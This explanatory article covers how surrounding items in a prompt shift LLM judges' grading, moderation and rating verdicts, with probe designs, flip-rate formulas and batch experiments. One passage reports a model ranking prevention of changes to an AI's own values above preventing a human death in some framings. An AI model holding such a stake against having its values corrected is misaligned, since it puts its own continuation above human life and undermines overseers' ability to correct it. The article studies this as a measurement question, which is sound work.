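# How context changes language model judgments, and how to test an item apart from its surroundings

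## What does it mean for a model's judgment to depend on context?

People use language models to grade student work, flag abusive comments and score what other models write. In each case, the model receives an item and returns a verdict on it. A context effect is a change in that verdict caused by the material around the item, while the item stays exactly the same.

One question in a corpus of school science tests asks how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. According to the reference answer, the optimum lies within the range. A student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which is clumsy but right, and the human grade is "correct". In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with about four billion parameters, to grade the answer as CORRECT, PARTIAL or INCORRECT. With no other student answers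 in the prompt, the model graded it CORRECT with a probability of 0.97. They then placed the same answer among 24 other student answers, drawn at random, and asked the model to grade each of the 25. The model graded it PARTIAL in the first such group (probability 1.00, rounded), PARTIAL in the second (0.85) and CORRECT in the third (1.00).

The prompt even contained the sentence "Each answer is graded on its own." A teacher who saw only one of these outputs would have no warning of a problem, because the model assigned high probability to every verdict, including the two that contradict the human grade.

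### How a model produces a rating

A model has no separate intake for the item, the instruction and the rest. Software joins all of it into one text, and a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why model outputs vary, go through what happens next. The network turns the tokens into a list of numbers for each position in the text. To choose the next token it uses the list at the last position, call it h. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, wᵢ, and a constant bᵢ, both fixed once training is over. The raw score of a candidate token measures how well its list matches h, and a second step turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

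zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the tutorial's toy example, four candidates with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 get probabilities of 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. A model produces a rating through this same step at the place where the answer belongs. The candidates that matter there are the digits of the scale (0, 1 and 2 in the grading task), and the model writes one of them.

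The fixed list for the digit "2" is the same in every prompt, but h differs because it depends on the whole text so far. This happens through attention, in which each position computes weights for itself and all earlier positions, then takes a weighted average of their vectors. Hydari and Iqbal work out one such average with made-up numbers for the three words "refund order please", where the last word puts 31% of the weight on the first word, 44% on the second and 25% on itself. Real models repeat the operation over many layers. A well-trained model may learn to put little weight on the neighbours when the task is to judge one item, but nothing in the architecture confines the computation to that item.

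When a prompt contains several items, the model's earlier verdicts can also affect later ones, because each verdict becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. When the model grades the twelfth of 25 answers, its input includes the other 24 answers and the 11 grades it has already written. Xie and Alanwar call a grader *separable* if an item's verdict depends neither on the other items in the prompt nor on the item's position among them. Anyone who grades many items at once and then treats the grades as independent is assuming separability, usually without stating it.

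*TrustJudge* (2025) treats a judge's assessment as a probability for each possible score. The usual practice keeps only the most likely score. Another common method, used in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), averages the scores, weighted by their probabilities. The choice affects which context effects can be detected. Suppose a model puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5, but in a different context puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 3. The written score is 4 both times, while the weighted average falls from 4.4 to 3.6. Near a tie, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change the written score by a full point while the average barely moves.

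### Judges, batches and the price of a prompt

Researchers call a large language model that scores, grades or moderates content an *LLM judge*. For example, in *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for estimating how far model output can be trusted, the judge receives a question, a response and an instruction to score the response. The scale can have two options (correct or incorrect), three (with "uncertain" in between) or five, or it can be any number from 0 to 1.

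People put 25 answers into one prompt to save money. Every request has to repeat the instruction, which is often longer than the item. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate the savings for a typical social-science project that codes 100,000 texts on four variables. One text and one variable per prompt takes 400,000 requests. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt takes 4,000 and cuts token costs by more than 80%. Moderation volumes are larger still. The content moderation guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the example of a platform with a billion posts a month and bases its cost estimate on a prompt for batch processing. The posts alone come to 28.6 billion tokens. Sending a 300-token moderation policy with each post would add another 300 billion.

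Pipal and colleagues also tested whether batching reduces accuracy. On 3,962 tweets with expert labels, six of the eight commercial models they tried lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at batch sizes up to 100, and they conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models. However, individual verdicts can change even when accuracy doesn't. If ten verdicts in a hundred change from right to wrong and another ten change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty verdicts have changed.

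### Terms

The *judged item* is the text, image or case the model must rate or decide on. The *surround* is everything else in the model's input apart from the instruction: other items, earlier verdicts, scores someone has supplied, or, for an image, the rest of the picture. An *isolated judgment* is the one the model gives when a fresh prompt contains only the instruction and the item. It is not necessarily the correct judgment.

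A *batch* is a set of items in one prompt that should each get a separate verdict, and an item's *slot* is its place in the batch. The student answer above was in slots 14, 15 and 8 of its three batches. *Joint evaluation* also puts several items into one prompt, but does so to compare them. The two kinds of prompt can look the same, and differ only in whether the person who wrote the prompt wants an item's neighbours to affect how it is judged.

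*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which asks models to rate how various outcomes feel, uses both ends of this range and a step between them. In one condition, the model rates each outcome in a separate prompt. In another, it rates the outcomes in sequence with its earlier ratings still in view, much as a person does in a laboratory session. In the third, it rates all of them in one pass and returns a numbered list. The study notes that the terse list format alone could lead a model to spread its ratings over the scale. A gap between isolated and joint ratings therefore may not come from comparing the outcomes.

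Context can shift a judgment in two directions. *Contrast* moves it away from the surroundings, and *assimilation* moves it towards them. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just come out of hot water, which is contrast. A plain house may look better on a handsome street than in a field, which is assimilation. Suppose a model gives an essay 6 out of 10 alone, then grades it again after four essays that deserve a 9. A 5 would be contrast, and a 7 would be assimilation. The same surroundings could produce either, so the direction has to be measured. The student answer's fall from CORRECT to PARTIAL would be contrast if the other 24 answers were mostly better and assimilation if they were mostly worse, but we can't tell which from a single answer graded among randomly drawn others.

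### Noise, wording and context

Two other things also make a verdict change, and it is easy to mistake them for a context effect.

One is random variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Part of this variation is deliberate, because many systems draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. In the toy example above, the second candidate would appear in one run out of five. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top candidate. At temperature zero the system always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), which removes this source of noise. Xie and Alanwar used greedy decoding, so it did not affect the opening example.

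Some noise remains even then. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces it to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server processes together. (Engineers also call this group of requests a batch, but the requests share no text, unlike several items in one prompt.) If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide between them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several types of hardware and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and considerable between 0.2 and 0.8. The student answer got opposite verdicts at 0.97 and 1.00, so rounding is a very unlikely explanation. Rounding is more likely to have affected the 0.85 in the second batch, but the example does not depend on that figure.

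The other effect that can be mistaken for context dependence is sensitivity to wording, where the verdict changes when someone rewords the instruction or relabels the items without changing the meaning of the request. Xie and Alanwar tested this on the student answer as well. In the first batch, its verdict stayed PARTIAL, at 1.00, both when they renamed the item labels and when they reworded the instruction.

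A context effect is the change in a model's judgment that remains when the instruction and the item are identical and only the surrounding material differs. It can be compared with the effects of numerical noise and of changes to the labels or instruction by measuring the share of decisions each one changes. Across five models of four to nine billion parameters, on grading and on rating the harm in comments, numerical noise changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions. New labels or a reworded instruction, whichever had the larger effect, changed 4.2–8.4%, and a new random batch changed 11–22%. The batch figure includes some noise because every new run adds its own, so it needs to be compared with the smaller figures.

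Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made a similar comparison for choices between pairs of countries, such as which has "better vibes" or which is more democratic. The surround was a writing task. The model chose while it worked on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. For Llama-3.3-70B, they tested, question by question, whether the model's choices differed between two conditions. The difference was significant in 8 of 150 tests for changes of temperature, which is about what a 5% significance level produces by chance, in 3 of 30 for paraphrases, and in 22 of 60 for changes of writing task. These are shares of tests, not of decisions, so the 37% for writing tasks can't be compared with the 11–22% above. The surround is also harder to separate from the instruction here than in a batch of student answers. A request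 to argue inside a Reddit post changes what the model has to do and could fairly be called a new instruction, so a study has to say where it draws the line between the two.

Some context effects are appropriate. The comment "You're dead" is banter under a video game clip but may be a threat under a photograph of a named person, and a good moderator would take that difference into account. Whether context should affect a judgment depends on the task. The science answers were to be graded individually against a reference answer, so the other students' answers were irrelevant. If the teacher had asked for a ranking of the class, the grader would have needed to compare them.

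### What is at stake

When the surrounding material is irrelevant, a context effect means that a student's mark depends on which other students' answers were in the prompt, or that whether a comment is removed depends on what else was in the queue. The people affected can't see this, and neither can an operator who looks at one verdict at a time.

The same problem affects the evaluation of AI systems, because LLM judges do much of the scoring. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) examined systems in which several models exchange messages before one of them answers. When the judges also saw these messages, some rated the same answer higher and others rated it lower, so a single correction would not work for all judges. The result of comparing two systems could therefore depend on which judge is used and what it is shown.

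Claims about what a model "thinks" of something, values or prefers rest largely on ratings and choices that researchers have elicited under one set of conditions. Trhlik and colleagues repeated a well-known type of study that infers a model's values from thousands of choices between outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving a sum of money. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between writing tasks (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another did change. For the median pair, the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the choice was part of a school essay, in two regions when it was part of a video script, and in none under the other three conditions. A researcher who had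 tested only the school essay would have reported an alarming preference that did not appear in the news article.

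## How can a probe separate the judged item from its surround?

When Qwen3-4B graded the same science answer PARTIAL in one batch and CORRECT in another, the two prompts differed in several ways: the 24 other answers, their order, the position of the judged answer, and the verdicts the model had written before reaching it. We can't tell from this comparison alone which of these differences affected the grade. A probe compares prompts that differ in only one of these ways, or in as few as possible. Every probe leaves something uncontrolled, so a careful study needs several.

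### Alone, with new neighbours, in a new order

The simplest probe compares a model's verdict on an item within its surround with its verdict on the same item alone in a fresh prompt. It keeps the instruction the same and removes the whole surround at once. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, ran this comparison on twelve models. Each model answered a yes/no question, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, in a clean conversation. It then answered the same question about the same item after 5 to 50 earlier turns with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Temkit ran every condition ten times and compared the shares of each answer.

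This probe shows that the surround affects the judgment, but not which part of the surround has the effect. In a batch, the list format may also account for some of the gap.

Giving the item new neighbours avoids that problem, because both prompts then contain a full batch. Xie and Alanwar shuffled all 2,000 items of a task, cut the sequence into batches of 25, and then repeated this with a fresh shuffle. Each item got new neighbours and usually a new slot. To keep the slot fixed, they also built batches by filling each slot with the item from the same slot in a different old batch, so an item in slot 14 stayed there but got 24 new neighbours.

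Random neighbours reveal the size of a context effect but not its direction. To tell contrast from assimilation, an experimenter must choose neighbours that are clearly better or clearly worse than the item. Comparing batches also misses any shift that all batches share. If a model flags a comment in every batch but not when the comment is alone, only a comparison with the isolated judgment reveals the difference.

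Reordering keeps the same neighbours but changes their arrangement. Shuffling the whole batch usually moves the judged item too, which mixes the effect of its slot with the effect of the order. It is cleaner to hold the item in place and shuffle the others. Xie and Alanwar held five slots per batch and shuffled the remaining twenty, so each held item also kept four of its neighbours in place, and the probe slightly understates the effect of order. The first slot needs separate treatment because the model writes that verdict before any other. Reordering changed only 4.0% of decisions there, against 10–12% in the other held slots. Even with the slot fixed, a new order changes both the sequence of texts and the sequence of earlier verdicts, so reordering can't show which of the two the model responded to.

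### Neutral filler and graded controls

If a model's verdict changes after ten abusive comments, the cause may be the abuse, the length of the prompt, or the fact that the model has already been judging things. Filler is text that keeps the prompt the same length but leaves out the suspected feature, such as the abuse.

A neutral condition is hard to choose. Temkit first used a balanced history of judgments, half "yes" and half "no". With 50 such turns, the share of "no" answers on 21 code-review items moved by 30 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and by 45 for Llama 3.2 3B. Temkit then replaced the judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The shift shrank to 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few items, and to 18 points for Llama. Most of the original shift therefore came from the earlier judgments, though for Llama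 some of it came from having any earlier conversation at all.

The direction of these shifts is less clear than their size. Temkit describes them as shifts towards "no". But its formula subtracts the share of "no" answers in a clean conversation from the share after the history, and the results are negative, which means there were fewer "no" answers after the history. Token probabilities from the same two models also suggest a shift towards "yes", which became more likely after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories.

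No text is neutral in every respect, and even factual filler sets a pattern when it consists of fifty short answers. An alternative is to add the surround in steps. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) has a judge score a text in three conditions: with no extra information, with a note that the text is a revision, and with a full record that includes the attempt and an earlier score. Without the middle condition, an experimenter would attribute any effect of the word "revision" to the earlier score. The last step adds the attempt and the score together, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the score.

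*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* varies the context in smaller steps. A model answers a question, then answers it again after seeing a claim in one of four forms: as plain text, repeated six times, as the view of six named people, or as the view of six named people, one of whom has a title such as "team leader". Judges then rate the second answer without seeing the added text. Repetition hardly changed the ratings. Adding names lowered them by 0.07 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and adding a title lowered them by a further 0.03 to 0.04.

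These are changes in the item, because the messages altered what the model wrote. To measure the judge's own reaction, the experiment has the judge rate the same second answer twice, with and without the messages. Any study in which the context can affect the item's author as well as the judge needs this step.

### An empty item in a full context

The opposite approach keeps the surround and removes the item. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced this probe for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave the model two labelled film reviews, "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive), and then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". Nothing in "N/A" favours either label, so an unbiased model would split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 put 61.8% on Positive.

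Zhao and colleagues used this figure to correct later answers. They divided the probability of each label by the probability that the label received for the empty item, and chose the label with the larger result:

corrected score of a label = p(label | item) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose a real review gets 60% Positive and 40% Negative in the same prompt. The corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the verdict becomes Negative. The correction raises the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. The original experiments averaged over three empty inputs ("N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string), and accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of the time. The method is still used as a baseline, for example in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, which tests its own remedy for judges that favour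 certain scores whatever the input.

The 61.8% reflects both the context and models' bias toward words that are common in their training data. On a set of texts divided evenly among 14 categories, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". To isolate the effect of the context, an experimenter has to put the empty item into two different contexts and compare the results.

In grading and moderation, an empty item often has a correct verdict. A student who writes "N/A" deserves INCORRECT, and a comment that reads "N/A" is harmless. An even split is then the wrong target, although comparing two surrounds still works. The probe may also miss contrast effects, such as when a model marks an essay down because the others are better. Such an effect depends on the difference between the essays, and an empty item gives the model little to compare.

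### Editing a half-written answer

A neighbouring item can affect the judged item's verdict through its text or through the verdict the model has already given that neighbour. In an ordinary batch, the two change together. Xie and Alanwar separated them by letting the model write its list of grades, cutting the list off just before the judged item's digit, editing what came before, and reading the model's probabilities for that digit.

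One edit replaces the earlier verdicts with those from another batch and keeps the neighbours' texts. Another replaces the texts and keeps the verdicts. A third replaces both. Both texts and verdicts mattered, but their effects were not additive, because the change from the third edit did not equal the sum of the changes from the other two.

Cutting and restarting the model's output might itself change that output, so the method needs a check. With no edit, the procedure reproduced the original grade in 97.8–99.5% of harm and grading cases. The method's main weakness is that edited prompts can be strange. An excellent answer may end up next to another student's grade of INCORRECT, and the model may react to the mismatch. Setting all earlier grades to the lowest level is stranger still, and produces output the model would probably never write. The probe also requires a model whose half-finished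 output the experimenter can rewrite, which is easy with open weights.

### Why every comparison needs a noise baseline

A flip rate is the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions. Random noise doesn't cancel out in this rate as it tends to in an average score, because a change in either direction counts as a flip. Even a model whose verdicts don't depend on the neighbours will therefore show a flip rate above zero. To interpret the rate, we need to know how many decisions change for reasons unrelated to the surround.

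Xie and Alanwar used rounding noise, new item labels and a reworded instruction as baselines, and subtracted the largest of the three from the flip rate between batches.

A baseline has to come from the same kind of prompt as the effect it is compared with. For Qwen3-8B, renaming the item labels changed 1.5% of harm decisions when each comment was judged alone, but 4.7% in batches of 25. A baseline from single comments would have made the effect of replacing the neighbouring comments look larger than it was.

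Trivial changes aren't always easy to identify. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reverses the order in which the prompt describes the scores, replaces the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, and attaches a score to the reference answer. The first two changes don't alter what the prompt asks for and would serve as baselines. The attached score adds new material, so its effect is a context effect.

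Random sampling adds much more noise. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common score. If a response gets its usual score in 80% of runs, two ratings of it will differ at least 32% of the time. Rating such responses once alone and once in context would therefore show an apparent context effect on about a third of them, even if the context did nothing. Greedy decoding avoids this, as does repeating each condition many times.

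### From one item to a flip rate

Xie and Alanwar describe an item's context by its *slot*, its *membership* (which other items share the prompt), and the *order* of those items. A separable grader gives each item the same verdict in every such context.

To measure a departure from separability, let p be the share of contexts in which an item gets a "yes". Now draw two contexts at random. The chance of "yes" and then "no" is p(1 − p), and the chance of "no" and then "yes" is the same. Together:

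chance of a flip = 2p(1 − p)

An item with p = 0.9 gets the same verdict in nine contexts out of ten, but it flips between two random batches 18% of the time because either batch can produce the less common verdict. The chance of a flip is 2% at p = 0.99 and peaks at 50% at p = 0.5. It is zero only if the item always gets the same verdict.

The flip rate of a dataset is the average over its items. Without noise, it is zero exactly when all decisions are separable. The average gives little information about how the flips are distributed among items. A rate of 18% could mean that every item has p = 0.9, or that 36% of the items have p = 0.5 and the rest never change. Telling these cases apart takes more than two batches per item.

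The formula also shows why comparisons between batches can't replace the isolated judgment. For the p = 0.9 item, the answer in a random batch differs from the isolated answer 10% of the time if the isolated answer is "yes" and 90% of the time if it is "no". The flip rate between batches is 18% in both cases.

### Order, slot and membership

If a yes/no decision has probability p of being yes, its variance is p(1 − p), which is half the chance of a flip. We use variance because it can be split into parts that add up. In a random batch, an item's slot, membership and order are independent, so we can find the contribution of each by redrawing some and keeping the others. The flip rates in this table are invented.

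| Condition, compared with the original batch | What changes | Sources of the flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the slot, reorder the others | order | order | 8% |
| Reorder the whole batch | order, slot | order + slot + interaction | 11% |
| Keep the slot, new neighbours | order, membership | order + membership + interaction | 12% |
| New random batch | order, slot, membership | all four | 14% |

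A new random batch and a reordered batch differ only in whether the neighbours are new, so membership accounts for 14 − 11 = 3 points. Likewise, the slot accounts for 14 − 12 = 2 points. Order accounts for 8, which leaves 1 of the 14 points for the interaction, where the same neighbours have a different effect depending on where the judged item is placed among them.

The order changes in all four conditions, because there is no earlier order to preserve when the neighbours are new. Every run also adds rounding noise, so the 8 points for order include some. If rerunning the same prompts changes 1% of decisions, about 1 of those 8 points is noise. None of the true contributions can be negative, so an estimate clearly below zero is a sign of sampling error or a flaw in the design.

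### Why small effects on scores flip many decisions

Suppose each decision depends on a hidden (latent) score, and the model outputs "yes" when the score is above a threshold. Part of the score comes from the item and part from the context. Let the scores have a variance of 1, and let D be the share of that variance that comes from the context. When the same item appears in two independent contexts, its two scores share only the item's part, so their correlation is 1 − D.

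If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, geometry gives the flip rate. Suppose a random point on a plane is drawn from a normal distribution centred where two lines cross at an angle θ, and is equally likely to lie in any direction from that centre. The point's positions along the two lines are then normally distributed, with correlation cos θ. When cos θ = 1 − D, these positions have the same correlation as the two scores and can stand in for them.

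The decisions differ when one measurement is positive and the other negative. This happens when the point falls into one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of θ. Together they take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so:

flip rate = θ / π

For small angles, cos θ is close to 1 − θ²/2. This makes D about θ²/2 and θ about √(2D), which gives:

flip rate ≈ √(2D) / π

With D = 0.01, the square root of 0.02 is 0.141, and dividing by π gives a flip rate of 4.5%. With D = 0.10, the exact formula gives 14.4%. Increasing the context's share of the variance tenfold therefore only about triples the flip rate, and halving the flip rate requires cutting that share to a quarter.

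Context changes decisions only for items near the threshold. If it typically moves a score by some small distance, the items at risk are those within roughly that distance of the threshold, and their number grows in proportion to the distance. Variance grows with the square of the distance, so a context that contributes 1% of the variance moves scores by about 10% of their standard deviation, and many items lie that close to the threshold. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.99 between the scores from two batches might conclude that the batch hardly matters, although one decision in 22 has changed.

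Fewer decisions flip when the threshold is far from the median, because fewer items lie near it. If the threshold is h standard deviations away, the approximate flip rate is multiplied by exp(−h²/2). When only 16% of items exceed the threshold (h = 1), a source that accounts for 1% of the variance flips about 2.7% of decisions.

Accuracy measures hide the effect for the same reason. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a model's scores have an AUROC of 0.841 when averaged over many contexts, and the context of a single batch contributes 10% of the score variance within each class. By Xie and Alanwar's formula, AUROC drops only to 0.829. But with the threshold midway between the two classes, about 11% of decisions change from one batch to the next.

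All of this assumes that scores are normally distributed and that context affects every item equally, and neither is exactly true. In Xie and Alanwar's data, the estimated D varied with the choice of threshold by a factor of up to 2.8 on harm and up to 5.2 on star ratings, whereas a single latent score with one D should give the same estimate at every threshold. The share of items whose verdict changed at least once in fifteen batches was also 1.8 percentage points higher than the model predicted, which suggests that some items are more sensitive to context than others. Most of the model's other predictions on harm and grading were within about a percentage point of the measured rates, so the square-root rule seems good enough for estimating how many decisions an effect will flip.

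### A small design from start to finish

Suppose a moderator wants to know whether earlier comments affect a model's verdict on "Great job, genius", which could be praise or mockery. The model has to answer "flag" or "keep". The moderator tests the comment in four conditions: alone, after nine factual questions with their answers, after nine harmless comments each marked "keep", and after nine abusive comments each marked "flag".

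For each condition with earlier turns, the moderator draws 40 random sets of earlier turns and averages the probability of "flag" across them. If this probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sets, the average has a standard error of about 0.03. Rewording the instruction moves the averages by up to 0.05, so the moderator ignores smaller differences. The table shows possible results.

| Alone | After facts | After harmless | After abusive | Conclusion |
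|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | No effect larger than the baseline |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | Any earlier conversation raises the probability |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.71 | Earlier judging raises it, whatever the verdicts |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Contrast |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Assimilation |

Results may be mixed. Suppose the average probability is 0.50 for the comment alone, 0.60 with factual filler, 0.50 with harmless neighbours and 0.70 with abusive ones. Compared with the comment alone, harmless neighbours seem to do nothing and abusive ones seem to raise the probability by 0.20. But the result with filler suggests that any earlier conversation adds 0.10, and that harmless neighbours then lower the probability by 0.10 while abusive ones raise it by another 0.10. Without the filler, the moderator would have concluded that only abusive comments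 matter.

If the result is assimilation, the moderator still doesn't know whether the abusive texts or the repeated word "flag" caused it. A further test leaves the abusive comments in place but changes their verdicts to "keep". If the average falls from 0.70 to about 0.30, as low as after harmless comments, the verdicts probably caused the assimilation, and if it stays at 0.70, the texts probably did. A value near 0.50 would suggest that texts and verdicts contribute about equally. The caveat about mismatched prompts applies here too, since a model may react oddly to abusive comments labeled "keep".

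The moderator can also replace "Great job, genius" with "N/A". If "N/A" gets a 0.05 chance of "flag" after harmless comments and 0.25 after abusive ones, the context affects the judgment in a way that doesn't depend on the comment. If both figures are 0.05, the moderator can't tell from this test whether the context only affects ambiguous comments or "N/A" is too clearly harmless for any context to change the result.

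Even a clean result would hold only for this comment. Its score of 0.50 is right at the threshold, where a small change in the score is enough to change the decision. The moderator would have to repeat the test on many comments, including some clearly harmless and some clearly abusive ones, before drawing any conclusion about the model.

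## How often do verdicts change with the other items in the prompt?

A single comment or student answer can show that neighbouring items affect a verdict, but not how often they do. Xie and Alanwar measured this by running their probes on 2,000 items for each of three tasks.

In the harm task, models rated social media comments on five levels, from ordinary chat to credible threats. Any rating at or above the level for insults and harassment counted as flagging the comment. In the grading task, they marked student answers to science questions, and the decision was whether the answer was correct. In the star task, they predicted how many stars customers had given in Yelp reviews, and four or five stars counted as positive.

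Each model rated all 2,000 items one at a time, then three more times in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into 80 batches each time. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters did all three tasks. Four larger ones, with 14 to 32 billion, later did the harm and grading tasks. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of decisions that changed between two random batches, followed by the largest noise baseline (rounding, new labels or a reworded instruction).

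| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 / 6.2 | 11.7 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 / 4.4 | 10.7 / 4.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 / 5.9 | 21.7 / 8.4 | 3.5 / 2.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 / 6.5 | 15.6 / 8.0 | 2.9 / 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 / 3.8 | 9.1 / 2.8 | |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 / 5.5 | 10.3 / 4.7 | |
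| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 / 2.6 | 5.9 / 1.8 | |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 / 3.2 | 10.6 / 4.3 | |

On harm and grading, a new batch changed an average of about one in seven of the smaller models' decisions (range 11–22%) and one in ten of the larger models' (6–15%). These rates exceed the largest baseline by 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points for the smaller models and 4.2 to 9.1 points for the larger ones.

There is only weak evidence that the problem shrinks as models grow. The excess was smaller for the larger Gemma and GLM models on both tasks, but among the Qwen3 models it fell with size only on grading, not on harm. The larger models also ran on different hardware, and Gemma-4-31B used a different prompt template. An earlier run on 2,000 random comments suggests that size helps more against trivial changes to the prompt than against batching. Renaming the labels changed 24.2% of isolated decisions for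 a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% at 4 billion and 1.1% at 8 billion. Putting the comments into batches changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8% for the same three models.

For star ratings, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions, 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points above the baseline. The written rating changed for 16–21% of reviews, but about four in five of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as from four stars to five. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar decided to call the effect general only if, on each task, at least three of the five models showed an excess clearly above two points. All five did on grading and none did on stars, so they claim the effect only for judgments with real ambiguity.

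Ambiguity explains only some of these changes. Xie and Alanwar called a model unsure about an item if, with the item alone in the prompt, it gave the positive decision a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. On harm and grading, verdicts on these items changed between batches 14–38% of the time. Verdicts on items the model was sure about changed 6–21% of the time, so an operator can't find the unstable verdicts just by looking for low confidence. Smaller batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those made with the item alone, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

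### Why accuracy barely moves

Anyone who checked these graders against human labels would have seen little wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, which compares harmful and harmless comments in pairs: 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here is an invented example with four comments in two batches:

| Comment | Human label | Score in first batch | Score in second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
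| A | harmful | 3 | 1 |
| B | harmful | 1 | 3 |
| C | harmless | 2 | 0 |
| D | harmless | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the model flags every comment that scores 2 or more. It flags A and C in the first batch and B and D in the second, so all four decisions change. Accuracy is 50% both times because the model makes two errors in each batch, though on different comments. AUROC is 0.75 both times because the harmful comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless comment.

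A short formula covers the general case. A yes/no decision that differs between two conditions must be wrong in exactly one of them. The flip rate is therefore the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of items that are wrong in both:

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

If a model gets 25% of items wrong in each of two batches and 18% wrong in both, 14% of its decisions changed between batches. At the error rates in this experiment (20–38%), two batches with equal accuracy could have differed on anywhere from 0% of decisions to a maximum of 41–74%, depending on the error rate.

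In the smaller models, moving items from isolated prompts into batches changed AUROC on harm and grading by between −0.033 and +0.010. The change was larger than chance would explain for six of the ten combinations of model and task, but few people would reject a grader over a difference this small.

AUROC also depends only on how the comments rank, so it doesn't show whether a model has become more lenient toward all of them. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

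In batches, the larger models' AUROC on harm rose by 0.011 to 0.057, because in isolation they gave many comments the same level, and ties lower AUROC. Validating on labelled comments would have made batching look better for these models, even though 8–15% of their decisions on harm changed from one batch to the next.

### Order matters more than membership

Xie and Alanwar estimated how much order, slot and membership each contribute for the five smaller models on harm and grading. The first column of percentages shows shares of the variance that the batch adds to the hidden score, and the second shows shares of the changed decisions.

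| Source | Share of the variance | Share of changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 42–69% | 62–80% |
| Slot | 9–32% | 5–17% |
| Membership | 1–25% | 0–14% |
| Interaction of slot and membership | −7 to 18% | −2 to 16% |

The negative values reflect sampling error. Order accounts for a larger share of the changed decisions than of the variance because, under the square-root rule, the first small amount of variance changes the most decisions.

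When Granite-3.3-8B graded answers in batches of 25, shuffling a batch changed 20.6% of its decisions, and moving an answer to an entirely new batch changed 21.9%. The other answers still matter, since a model that ignored them wouldn't react to their order. But a teacher who always has the model grade the same class together gets almost as much instability as one who mixes classes, as long as the order varies.

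The evidence that membership matters separately is weaker than it first appeared. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar decided how to measure membership's share of the variance and defined success as an estimate clearly above zero on at least two tasks for at least three models. By that measure, membership accounted for 22–44% of the variance, and the estimate was clearly above zero for every model on both tasks.

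However, the measure used the five slots that the experiment held fixed, one of which was the first. Reordering has little effect on items in the first slot, which made up a fifth of this sample but is only one of 25 slots in a real batch. The measure therefore understated the effect of order and overstated the effect of membership. With the slots weighted correctly, the share fell to 10–30%, and only one model passed on both tasks. When Xie and Alanwar added items that had kept their slots by chance, three models passed again. They call the result borderline.

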